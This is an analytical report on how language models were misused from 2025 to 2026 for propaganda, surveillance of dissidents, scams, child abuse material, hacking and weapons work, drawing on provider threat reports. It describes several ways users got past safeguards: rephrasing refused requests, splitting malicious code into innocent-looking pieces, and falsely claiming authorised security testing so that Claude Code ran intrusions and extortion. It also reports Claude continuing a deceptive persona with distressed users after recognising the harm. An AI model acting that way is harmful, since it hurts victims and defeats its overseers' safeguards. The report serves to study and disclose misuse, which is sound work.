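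Anthropic banned four people who used Claude to write and edit for Russian state media. One, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, spread false claims about Moldova's president before the September 2025 parliamentary election. Another prepared captions and voice-over scripts for live television, at least some of which aired. In one of these operations, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the caveats. Anthropic gives only one view count for a post matching the users' work in Claude, about 2,000 on Telegram. It could not tell how much of the outlets' work was written or edited with Claude.

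"Dark Clark" got the highest rating of all, Category Five. The operators claimed in internal reports that they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one such event had taken place. A Polish report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entering the country, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

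This is weak evidence that AI-written propaganda spreads widely. The decisive step was a forged email to schools, which a person could have written in a few minutes. According to Bot Mutiny, in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to make campaign content. The operators also took credit for events they had no part in, so OpenAI advised against taking their claims at face value. Other parts of the campaign used fakes that ChatGPT had helped write. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that some of the campaign's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

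The "Bogus Bylines" operation is better evidence that models help influence operations. Its operators invented seven Western journalists, wrote articles about the war between the United States and Iran, and used ChatGPT to improve the English and draft emails to editors. The articles started appearing in July 2025 and became more frequent once the war began, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). One outlet that ran them had almost two million Facebook followers. The British site Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to produce such convincing English a few years earlier.

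Some of the almost 100 articles did not need an editor's approval. One of the invented journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site. Anyone can sign up to post there, and staff do not review posts before publication.

The operators behind "Bogus Bylines" reached established outlets with their articles, but they also produced batches of social media comments that got few likes, views or replies. Because the same group used the same model on much the same subject, the case allows a rough comparison of the two channels, though articles and comments differ in other ways too. Across its 30 cases, OpenAI also found that operations that got material into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

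### Reports, contracts and software

In 2021, CSET tested GPT-3 as a substitute for the writers at Russia's Internet Research Agency, which the oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin had financed. Investigators have since linked both "Dark Clark" and the Central African operation to Politology, an organisation that grew out of the network of Prigozhin, who also led the Wagner Group. The "Dark Clark" operators, however, mostly used ChatGPT to tell their superiors how well they were doing, rather than to replace writers as CSET had imagined.

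The operation also employed people at the Social Research Center, a research platform in Latin America that it ran through an invented manager, "Mia Clark". According to Antoniuk, the staff apparently did not know that they worked for Russians, and much of what the platform published seems to have been their own research. The operators found a model most useful for the paperwork.

The operator in Bangui used Claude to manage staff. Anthropic describes contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and a scoring system for employees' articles. The operator then asked Claude whom to keep and whom to dismiss. When Claude pointed out the political weighting in the scores, the operator gave the weighting a neutral name and continued. Claude refused to name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led the security forces to act against them.

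The people running three Iranian state-aligned operations used Claude for planning. They had it write manuals, design fake personas and prepare documents for a government ministry. One plan called for content in 20 languages. In China, the operators of "Data Center Bandwagon" asked ChatGPT to write code for managing accounts on several platforms and to polish a report on how to keep their Facebook accounts from being removed.

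Few of the early forecasts paid much attention to this office work, perhaps because it is dull. The work avoids the difficulty Nimmo described in 2024, since a report to a superior has a guaranteed reader. It can also be hard for a provider to recognise. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) notes that a meaningful share of threat activity consists of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on context, such as translating a text or building a website.

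Once a provider recognises an operation, the operators' paperwork can reveal far more than their propaganda. The "Dark Clark" reports described activities that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. Linvill said the operators' shortcut "helped get them caught". In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI traced AI-generated posts back to a much larger operation. The 2023 forecast that AI propaganda would be harder to discover may be right for a social network that sees only finished posts, but a provider that sees the instructions behind them has an advantage nobody had when people wrote propaganda by hand.

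The forecast about individual conversations has come true at least once. Users whom Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, copied an activist's Telegram account. They had Claude study about 8,400 of his posts and then hold live political conversations in his name. Anthropic banned the users. As far as it knows, the activist's contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two, but that scale measures how far an operation spreads, and a private conversation can matter a great deal to a few dozen people without spreading beyond them.

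### Monitoring critics

The same group also had Claude build profiles of people inside Iran, sorted by details such as age, city, political views and arrest history. OpenAI's lists of likely misuse from 2019 and 2020 treated language models as tools for writing and did not mention surveillance. Models at the time could not reliably work through large collections of messages. Current models can, and states now use them to read what their critics write.

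Some of the clearest cases come from China. Anthropic found a municipal cyber police unit that used Claude to monitor politically sensitive incidents daily. A local state security bureau produced briefings on dissidents abroad, asked for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and wrote a manual so that colleagues could use AI in the same way. In a related case, Claude first refused to write a report on suppressing unrest, but the user rephrased the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police control. Some other accounts got what they wanted over many sessions without any intervention.

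A different Chinese operation compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhist groups, Taiwanese Christians and Falun Gong members. The files listed weaknesses that officials could exploit. According to Anthropic, this work once took many teams of analysts, but a single office with an AI assistant was now producing thousands of investigations a month.

Models can also give operators skills they lack. One operator, who spoke no Arabic, tried to recruit informants in Syria to report on Uyghur fighters there. Claude wrote messages in the local dialect and translated the answers as they came in, although it declined to help with covert interrogation. In Mali, a lone consultant to the security authorities used Claude to design software for intercepting communications on every mobile network in the country. The consultant did not use Claude to read the intercepted messages, so the provider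 could see the system being built but not the people it would be used against.

OpenAI has reported similar requests. Users in the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign, whose language suggested ties to China's public security system, asked its model to design a system that would automatically collect posts by "key persons". OpenAI said the model gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it. In an earlier case, Chinese government entities asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for tracking the travel of people they considered high-risk and connected with Uyghurs.

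Commercial vendors are also involved. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account it linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence company. The user had Claude sort people on social media in Iran and the Gulf by location, social group and political leaning. Anthropic caught the project at a pilot stage and found no evidence that the later steps, which could include hacking people's devices, had been used against real targets.

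Difficulty reaching an audience limits propaganda but not surveillance, because a file on a dissident can do harm even if its only reader is a police officer. The Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads, therefore cannot measure this harm. Providers also rarely learn whether anyone was questioned or arrested as a result. There is good evidence that Claude reduced the labour involved, because investigators can see the work it did, but evidence of what happened to the people in the files would have to come from the victims, journalists or human rights groups.

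### Opinions and votes

None of these cases includes a measurement of changed opinions or votes. The best independent evidence on a real operation concerns a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack, Carl Ehrett, Darren Linvill and colleagues compared the site's articles from before and after it began using a language model in September 2023. After the change, the site published more and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

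The site therefore appears to have published more without a drop in quality. The study covers only one site, whose operators may have made other changes at the same time. As in CSET's GPT-3 survey, participants read what the researchers gave them, so the result does not show how many people would have found the site on their own.

An earlier experiment, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Josh Goldstein, Jason Chao, Shelby Grossman and colleagues, 2024), measured opinions more directly. It compared articles from real covert campaigns with versions written by GPT-3. About 24% of Americans who had read no article agreed with the propaganda's main claims, compared with 47% of those who read the original propaganda and 44% of those who read GPT-3's versions. Even a model from 2020 could write propaganda that worked nearly as well as the originals, at least when people answered questions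 right after reading it. Today's models write much better. The low view counts in the threat reports therefore seem to reflect difficulty reaching readers more than poor writing.

It is risky to conclude from low view counts that AI propaganda is harmless, because an operation might do more by convincing fifty party officials than by showing a slogan to a million uninterested people. Providers also see only part of what an operation does. Anthropic says it can't see what happens after an operation goes live, and relies on public research and other companies' data from then on. The Russian operation "Stop News" used other companies' AI tools to make videos for YouTube, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025). Chinese planning documents that OpenAI has seen favour open-weight models running on the operators' own machines, where no provider can monitor them. The cases that providers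 publish may therefore come from the less careful operators.

An operation that persuades large numbers of people in public must be visible to them, so journalists, researchers and social media companies can find it without knowing which model wrote the text. All Eyes on Wagner, for example, gave Anthropic the tip that led to the account in Bangui. Providers also search other platforms for text their models produced, and have found that many of the posts were ignored. It is therefore unlikely that many networks of fake accounts have won huge audiences without any of these groups noticing.

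The reply is much less convincing for private messages, which outsiders cannot search. It also does little to show how propaganda affects people who hear it on a radio station they trust. Researchers could survey listeners in the Central African Republic, but they would have to separate the effect of Claude's scripts from that of the station's nine years of broadcasts.

Election results do not show how much manipulation affects votes either. Moldova's governing party kept its majority in September 2025 despite the false claims about the president, but nobody knows how many more votes it would have won without them. In the reports of June to October 2026 discussed here, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic described an operation aimed mainly at the US midterm elections of 3 November. Those reports came out before the vote, so they could not cover anything discovered in the last weeks of the campaign.

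American parties were meanwhile using AI openly. In October 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee published a video in which an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, spoke words the real Schumer had said in an interview with a news outlet. Such a video can mislead people who think the footage is real. But it was not a covert influence operation, because the committee put its name on the video and voters and journalists knew who was responsible.

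## Fraud, sexual abuse and hacking

Most of the influence operations that providers have exposed failed to find an audience, but fraud can succeed with a very small one. A scammer can buy advertisements that reach thousands of people and profit from the few who reply. Talking to those few takes the most work, since the conversations can last weeks and are often in a language the scammer barely speaks. A language model can do much of that work. The medical spam that OpenAI reported in 2022 was only advertising text, but in the cases from 2025 and 2026, scammers also use models to carry on the conversations that follow.

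### Two scams from Cambodia

OpenAI's investigators divide a scam into three stages: the ping (making contact), the zing (stirring up a strong emotion) and the sting (asking for money). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) uses these stages to describe two operations that very likely both ran from Cambodia.

The operation OpenAI named "Date Bait" targeted young men in Indonesia. Its workers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating and escort service, Klub Romantis, and paid to show them on social media to men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. Men who clicked reached a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which offered a menu of women and relationships and then directed the men to Telegram.

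In one scam, workers using ChatGPT and automated software both messaged the target. They drew him onto a fake dating platform with a feed of AI-generated congratulations to imaginary clients who had won prizes. A "mentor" then set him a series of increasingly expensive tasks, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed him to continue. In the final stage, which the scammers called the "kill", they invented fees and deposits until he had sent as much as he could, and then blocked him.

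The scammers also used ChatGPT to run their office. They had it write daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to extract at the end, and translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. At least one user gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

The second operation, "False Witness", targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers used ChatGPT to write social media posts for at least six fake law firms that promised to recover the money. They invented lawyers, impersonated real ones and claimed to work under the supervision of the International Criminal Court. They also used ChatGPT to help forge bar association membership cards and confidentiality agreements meant to discourage victims from seeking help elsewhere. They asked for upfront fees, such as 15% of the sum they claimed to have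 recovered. The FBI warned the public, as did at least one law firm whose name the scammers had used.

Translation was the most common use of ChatGPT in "False Witness", and it is probably where a model saves a scam company the most. The company can hire people who do not speak the victims' language, and it can move to a new country without replacing them. A model also helps workers keep up a role. A worker who has never met an American lawyer can ask for a reply in the style of one, as several of the scammers' requests did.

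OpenAI judged that targeted advertising was a key reason people responded to the "Date Bait" scam, and that how a scam reaches people matters a great deal however much AI it uses.

The evidence on losses is poor. OpenAI says the "Date Bait" scam was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month, but it relied mainly on what the scammers typed. Their messages suggested hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure, and workers who report to a demanding boss have reason to exaggerate. The published currency conversions also need checking. One letter told a victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah. OpenAI converted this to $12,000 in its caption, but at recent exchange rates it is closer to $1,200.

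### Scam workers and their replacements

Some of the people running these scams may be victims themselves. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian network, which OpenAI found with the help of a lead from WhatsApp. The network ran investment, romance and gambling scams at once, and its members also posed as police officers collecting fines. Users had ChatGPT write job advertisements that promised flights, meals and visas. They kept records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines, and some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not determine any individual's circumstances, but the records fit what journalists and researchers have reported about forced labour in the region's scam compounds. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers other scam networks that probably came from Myanmar and Nigeria.

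A newer kind of operation needs far fewer workers. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio that had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of their users, while advertising the service as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 169,000 a day. A person who wrote one message every thirty seconds for eight hours would send 960, so matching that output would take about 175 people working every day.

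The studio still hired some real people, about one for every three AI personas. The people it hired made the video calls and followed users on social media, so that suspicious users could find a real person. Users paid to keep chatting. The figures are better evidence than the scammers' boasts in "Date Bait", because they come from traffic that Anthropic could count, but they do not show how much money anyone lost.

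Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed that the company was deceiving its customers or how it charged them. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, including some where users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but continued in character.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a fraud against employers, in which North Koreans used Claude to get remote jobs at technology companies under false identities and then to do the work. The wages were intended for North Korea's weapons programmes. Building the visible parts of websites and apps made up 61% of their activity, and other programming and scripting made up 26%. Most of their requests were therefore ones any programmer might make. Anthropic found the accounts through public reporting and information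 from other companies.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers used it for scams. The two uses are not equivalent, because someone who pastes in a suspicious text message protects one person, while a scammer's session may produce a script for hundreds of targets.

### Child sexual abuse material

Offenders use models to make sexual images of children, including fake ones for blackmail, and to write messages that win a child's trust. They also upload existing abuse images to chat applications. The best-known figures on this abuse are the numbers of reports that providers send to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house, which forwards them to police.

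OpenAI's child exploitation reports have risen steeply. Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* gives the figures for 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives those for 2026.

| Period | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

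The number of reports rose 79-fold between the first two periods, but the number of content items rose only 23-fold. A typical report covered three or four items in 2024 and about one by 2025. OpenAI may have begun to file a separate report for each item, which would inflate the 79-fold increase. Both counts grew by about 69% from 2025 to 2026, so that comparison is probably more reliable.

These numbers do not show how many people offended, because OpenAI may file several reports on one user or on one image that turns up in different places, and the totals include supplementary reports that add to earlier ones. They also do not show how many images were generated by AI, because OpenAI reports uploads as well as requests. A user who uploads an old photograph of abuse to ChatGPT generates a report even if the model produces nothing. Some of the increase must also come from ChatGPT's growth,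 and better detection would raise the numbers even if users' behaviour stayed the same.

Comparison with other companies is difficult because Google and other large AI developers publish how many reports they make but not what share involves AI, according to Ars Technica. NCMEC's analysis found that reports connected with generative AI rose by 1,325% between 2023 and 2024.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that looks for abuse material online, counts what it finds, so its figures do not depend on what providers choose to report. It recorded more than 8,000 reports of AI-generated material in the first half of 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse*. OpenAI's figures rose far more over the same period. The two organisations measure different things, but the gap is a good reason not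 to treat OpenAI's figures as a measure of how fast the problem is growing.

### Sexualised images of real people

Reports to NCMEC also leave out most abuse of adults. In early 2026 people used Grok, xAI's model built into the social network X, to mass-produce sexualised images of real people. An image of an adult woman digitally undressed without her consent would not normally lead to a report to NCMEC, however many people saw it.

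This abuse depicts a real person, unlike the stories in AI Dungeon, where players wrote about invented characters in what they took to be private. Unlike fraud, it does not have to deceive anyone. An image can humiliate the person it depicts even if everyone knows that Grok made it, so labels that mark images as AI-generated do little to help the victim.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

Evidence on hacking is more detailed than evidence on fraud or sexual abuse, largely because of one study. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had found the accounts. The researchers chose them from a larger group banned for the same reason that year, because they knew enough about what each account had done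 to describe it in detail.

The researchers summarized each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue has 14 tactics, which are goals such as getting into a network or stealing data, and hundreds of techniques for achieving them. They recorded 13,873 actions, which covered all 14 tactics and 482 techniques. Accounts averaged 16.7 actions each, and the median account used 16 different techniques, so an "action" seems to be one technique counted once per account, however often the person used it.

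Most of the activity was preparation for attacks. The study linked 560 accounts (67%) to developing malware, which is software built to damage or secretly control a computer. About 65% disguised files or code so that security products would not recognise them, and 55% tried to disable or get around such products. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised computer to others on the same network. Lateral movement and three other late-stage tactics together made up less than 9% of all actions.

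The study also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts.

| Part | Points | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clearly the person means harm, technical skill, known links to attackers, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model can help with the harm requested, and how easily the chosen interface allows automation |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or possible consequences, as judged by classifiers and investigators |

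Security specialists traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack fails if any one of them is missing. Guru and colleagues added them instead. For example, if a criminal has Claude build working malware but investigators know of no victim, the case might score 30 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 0 for impact. Multiplying these scores gives 0, so the case would disappear, while adding them gives 60. The drawback of adding is that the total measures how worried Anthropic is about a case and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

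### Why skill predicted risk so poorly

Guru and colleagues found that an attacker's skill and the number of techniques they used were both weak guides to how dangerous they were, although a security team would normally expect the most skilled attackers, and those with the widest range of methods, to be the most dangerous. Skill was itself part of the danger score, so they removed it and found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score. The correlation between the number of techniques and the score was 0.27. Squaring these correlations shows that skill and the number of techniques account for about 8% and 7% of the variation, respectively.

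The least skilled people in the study used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). A novice with a coding agent can use nearly as many techniques as an expert. Anthropic says this is because the model now supplies the expertise.

This is plausible, but the method would have weakened the correlations somewhat anyway. Claude graded each person's skill from their prompts and use of tools, and an expert who leaves the details to the model may not reveal much skill. Errors in a measurement usually weaken its correlation with anything else. The sample also included only people whose activity was serious enough to get them banned and extensive enough to describe. Skill might have mattered more if the study had included dabblers.

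Activity inside a victim's network was a better guide. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique was as strong a marker of a high score. But this result is partly built into the score, because it awards up to 30 points for consequences, and someone already moving through a company's computers is likely to have caused some. The scores were not checked against any outside measure, such as victims' losses, to test whether high scorers did more harm.

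### A rise from 33% to 56%

In the study's most quoted result, the share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take the increase as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more dangerous operations, but acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed.

The way cases were selected could have contributed a good deal to the higher scores in the second half of the year. Anthropic started work on a new classifier and another detection method after an extortion case it reported in August 2025, in the middle of the study. If such tools are better at finding intruders who operate inside networks, the sample would include more of them even if their number among all users stayed the same. The requirement for enough detail may have had a similar effect, since long operations run by agents leave more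 to describe than a few chat questions. The score also counts how much the model can help, so it could have risen because Claude improved, even if attackers made the same requests in both halves of the year. The risk would still have increased in that case.

The techniques changed much less than the scores. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, and the most common ones remained largely the same. Finding user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and automated theft of data by 6.2%, while malware and other tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. These shifts fit a move from preparation to live intrusion, but they are modest. If many accounts were close to the threshold between low and medium risk, a small rise in scores would have moved many of them into medium risk.

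The rise is good evidence that the accounts Anthropic caught and could describe became more worrying by its own standard, but weak evidence of how quickly hacking with AI has grown, because nobody knows how the 832 accounts compare with those Anthropic missed.

### From advice to action

The cases OpenAI described in October 2025 show the older way of using a model. ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's openly malicious requests, so the developer asked for pieces of code that each had innocent uses and then probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI's models wrote text and code in this case but did not run any of the attackers' tools. Chinese-speaking operators had ChatGPT write polite emails in several languages to trick academics and companies into opening them, and asked for help with small programs. OpenAI called these operators' programming competent but unsophisticated.

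Coding agents can also run the tools. In the extortion case from August 2025, one criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. According to Anthropic, Claude helped break into networks and selected which data to steal. It then analysed the victims' finances to work out how much each could pay, and the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. The criminal had falsely told Claude that the work was authorised security testing.

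In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude to attack about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state. The group told Claude that it worked for a cybersecurity firm carrying out defensive tests. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work independently, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary of Anthropic's findings by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

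The attackers had connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools so that it could act on what it found. It mapped a target's systems, exploited a weakness to get inside, collected passwords and keys, and used them to reach further systems. When it found software that nobody had prepared it for, it changed its approach. It also gathered and compressed tens of thousands of stolen records. The 80 to 90% figure covers the labour but not some of the most important decisions, since people chose the overall strategy and directed the final download.

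Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100. It had used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least that many, and several low-risk accounts used more. A list of techniques can show that somebody stole passwords and moved through a network, but not whether a person spent a month on it or a program did it overnight. The ATT&CK catalogue also had no entry for an agent that chooses and carries out one step after another.

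By September 2026 Anthropic had seen the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated. Russian spies targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine, and had AI agents test their malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer recognised it. Criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a data-extortion group, were stealing data in bulk from one software company within hours of first gaining access. A lone French-speaking activist attacked 42 political and related organisations and got into at least 14. The activist ran the campaign for a month on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared under those customers' names.

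Safeguards stopped some of this work. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian operator, but did less well when the operator split the work into smaller tasks. Anthropic now blocks some kinds of hacking outright on its most capable models, and uses a programme for verified security professionals to handle requests that defenders might also make.

Several of the most serious break-ins that Anthropic reported came from operations in which a person directed every step, so attacks in which the model acts more independently are not necessarily more damaging. Even in the most automated operations, people chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

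### Weapons

Anthropic's September report also described six cases of work on conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In the most advanced case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of software engineers to work on a guided rocket. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. A freelance team in Russia wrote software for attack drones and tested it on real electronic components. The remaining cases involved a Chinese proposal for a naval weapons system, planning software for attacks on air defences, Russian purchases that evaded trade controls, and research on foreign weapons.

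The biological cases are harder to judge. Anthropic described five in which scientists used Claude for research on viruses or toxins that could lead to medicines or to weapons. It did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. All of them either were in regions where Anthropic does not offer its services or reached Claude through intermediaries that hid the origin of their requests. In two cases, classifiers blocked the most dangerous requests or confined the researcher to weaker models. Anthropic judged that the help in the second of these cases was mostly clerical. In another case, a newer model drafted a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour, and the classifiers let it through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

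Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company concluded that such institutions want its models and often get around its access controls, but it did not treat the cases as a sign of an imminent biological threat. This is a careful reading, because a scientist who edits a grant proposal with Claude may have been able to write it alone, and the records do not show what happened in the laboratory.

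### How much more harm people can do

Uplift is the extra harm a person can do with a model compared with working without it. OpenAI and Anthropic have described it very differently. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods. It found no evidence that its models had given them new offensive abilities, or anything they could not have got from public sources. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals.

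The two findings conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI mainly asked whether attackers could do something new, and Anthropic agrees that the attacks are familiar and that none of its cases depended on an entirely new technique. Anthropic was mainly asking about efficiency, and in its view the same attacks now take fewer people and less time.

Making attacks cheaper can increase harm even if the methods stay the same. Suppose a break-in takes $50,000 worth of skilled labour and brings in $20,000 on average, so it isn't worth attempting. If an agent cuts the cost to $5,000, thousands of small companies become profitable targets. These figures are invented, but Anthropic expects this effect. OpenAI's test would not detect it, because almost everything an attacker does is already in some public source.

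The companies also looked at different periods and tools, so each may be right about the cases it saw. OpenAI's cases came from people who asked ChatGPT for text and code. Most of Anthropic's came from people who had agents carry out the tasks, and 80% of the accounts in its study had misused Claude Code. Anthropic says the cases in its September report were the most notable and novel it had found, so they are a poor guide to what an average criminal gains.

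Neither company has compared similar attackers with and without a model. Anthropic's claim that a campaign would once have needed a team rests on its investigators' experience. That experience is some evidence, but talented individuals broke into large organisations long before language models existed. Both companies also have an interest in the answer. OpenAI benefits if the public believes that its models add little to crime, and Anthropic uses its cases to argue for keeping customers' data and restricting access to its strongest models.

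The evidence is better for some kinds of uplift than for others. Anthropic's cases show fairly convincingly that one competent person can now do the work of several. In one case, AI agents did nearly all the work, collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. Anthropic could see those steps directly, so this evidence does not depend on the attacker's claims.

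The claim that attackers no longer need skill has weaker support. In a Chinese-speaking group that attacked about 50 organisations, at least two members had some technical training: both were computing students, and one had interned at a security company. Anthropic's August 2025 report has better evidence for the claim. It describes people with few technical skills who developed ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It also says that the North Korean job applicants seemed unable to do basic technical tasks without Claude. A provider is well placed to notice this because it can see the simple questions that a supposed expert asks.

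OpenAI's finding that models offered nothing new may already be out of date. The Chinese-speaking group ran agents around the clock to search for unknown flaws in security products. The agents found several, which the group confirmed in its own test laboratory, and one line of work on network equipment produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The method is not new, since human researchers find such flaws too, but the previously unknown flaws were not available from any public source.

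## How usage policies are written and revised

Providers write usage policies for their users, but their own staff also rely on them. Labelers use the policy to decide which sample conversations count as misuse, engineers train classifiers on those labels, and investigators look for a broken rule before they close an account. If the policy has no rule against something, staff are unlikely to label it or build a detector for it, and it will be missing from the provider's counts of misuse.

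OpenAI admitted in 2022 that it acted more slowly on some misuse of GPT-3, possibly including the stories in AI Dungeon, because it had no clear policy covering it.

Changing a rule also changes which conversations count as violations, so two violation rates can differ partly because the rules differed. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week and found that about 0.002% broke its election rules, or about five conversations if the figure refers to the whole sample. In 2024 Anthropic still prohibited all promotion of a candidate or party, so a volunteer who asked for help with an honest leaflet would have added to the count. By October 2026 the same request was allowed.

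Detection tools also influence the rules. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) lists the company's tools for detecting misuse among the things it considers when it revises its policy. This makes sense because a rule that nobody can check against the provider's records will mostly restrain people who would have behaved well anyway.

### From approval to monitoring

When OpenAI first opened its API, it reviewed what each developer planned to build before the product could launch. It also set quotas on the total number of tokens a customer could use and rate limits on how many requests a customer could send in a given time. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. The limits on output length described earlier were a similar control.

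Many early rules covered types of product. According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the company clarified in February 2021 that it did not permit tools for generating tweets or Instagram posts. That rule would have barred a tool that wrote captions for bakeries as well as one that ran fake accounts. Two weeks later OpenAI added detailed requirements for judging individual cases.

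Requiring OpenAI's approval can stop a harmful product before anyone uses it, provided the developer describes the plan honestly. However, it delays honest developers and forces some to give up harmless ideas. It is also much less useful against developers who lie or people who misuse an approved product. For example, OpenAI had approved AI Dungeon, but its players misused it.

Quotas and rate limits work even if nobody reads the text. A spammer who needs a million messages has to slow down or open more accounts, which may attract attention. But the limits don't stop a player who writes one forbidden story in an evening. They also restrict legitimate products that suddenly become popular, although OpenAI noted that rate limits helped customers control their expenses.

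OpenAI also tried to regulate what people did with the text after generating it. Its *Sharing & publication policy*, written for GPT-3, required people to review each output by hand before sharing it, put their own name or their company's name on it, and disclose the AI's role so clearly that no reader could miss it. A blog like Liam Porr's would have broken this policy.

In June 2022, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models, jointly published *Best practices for deploying language models*. The document advises providers to publish rules against material harm, such as harm from spam, fraud or astroturfing (faking grassroots support), to name the areas that need extra scrutiny, and to build systems to enforce the rules. The companies suggested rate limits, content filters, approval before launch and monitoring for unusual activity, but did not say how much of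 any of these was enough. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft contributed statements of support.

A few months later, on October 25, 2022, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval of their applications, though they still had to submit them. On November 9 it dropped the requirement to register applications and said it would use automated and manual monitoring instead. Three weeks later it released ChatGPT, whose users had no application to review. In February 2023 it merged its product and content rules into one policy.

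Monitoring lets a developer launch immediately and lets the provider judge what people do instead of what the developer promised. But the provider usually learns of misuse only after it has started. Customers also lose some privacy, and a faulty detector may block them when they have done nothing wrong. OpenAI said in March 2022 that it had become more confident in its ability to detect and respond to misuse, but it published no figures to support this.

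OpenAI now requires approval again for a few kinds of customer. The policy in force since November 20, 2026 requires it for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses, and for services that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models. The check partly makes up for the difficulty of telling the users of those services apart.

### Political campaigning at three companies

Providers' rules on political campaigning differ widely. OpenAI's, the strictest of the three large providers', prohibit political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and "demobilization", which means discouraging people from voting. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A candidate may ask ChatGPT to draft a speech, because a person will deliver it, but a campaign may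 not ask for emails tailored to different groups of voters, even if a staff member reads every email before it goes out.

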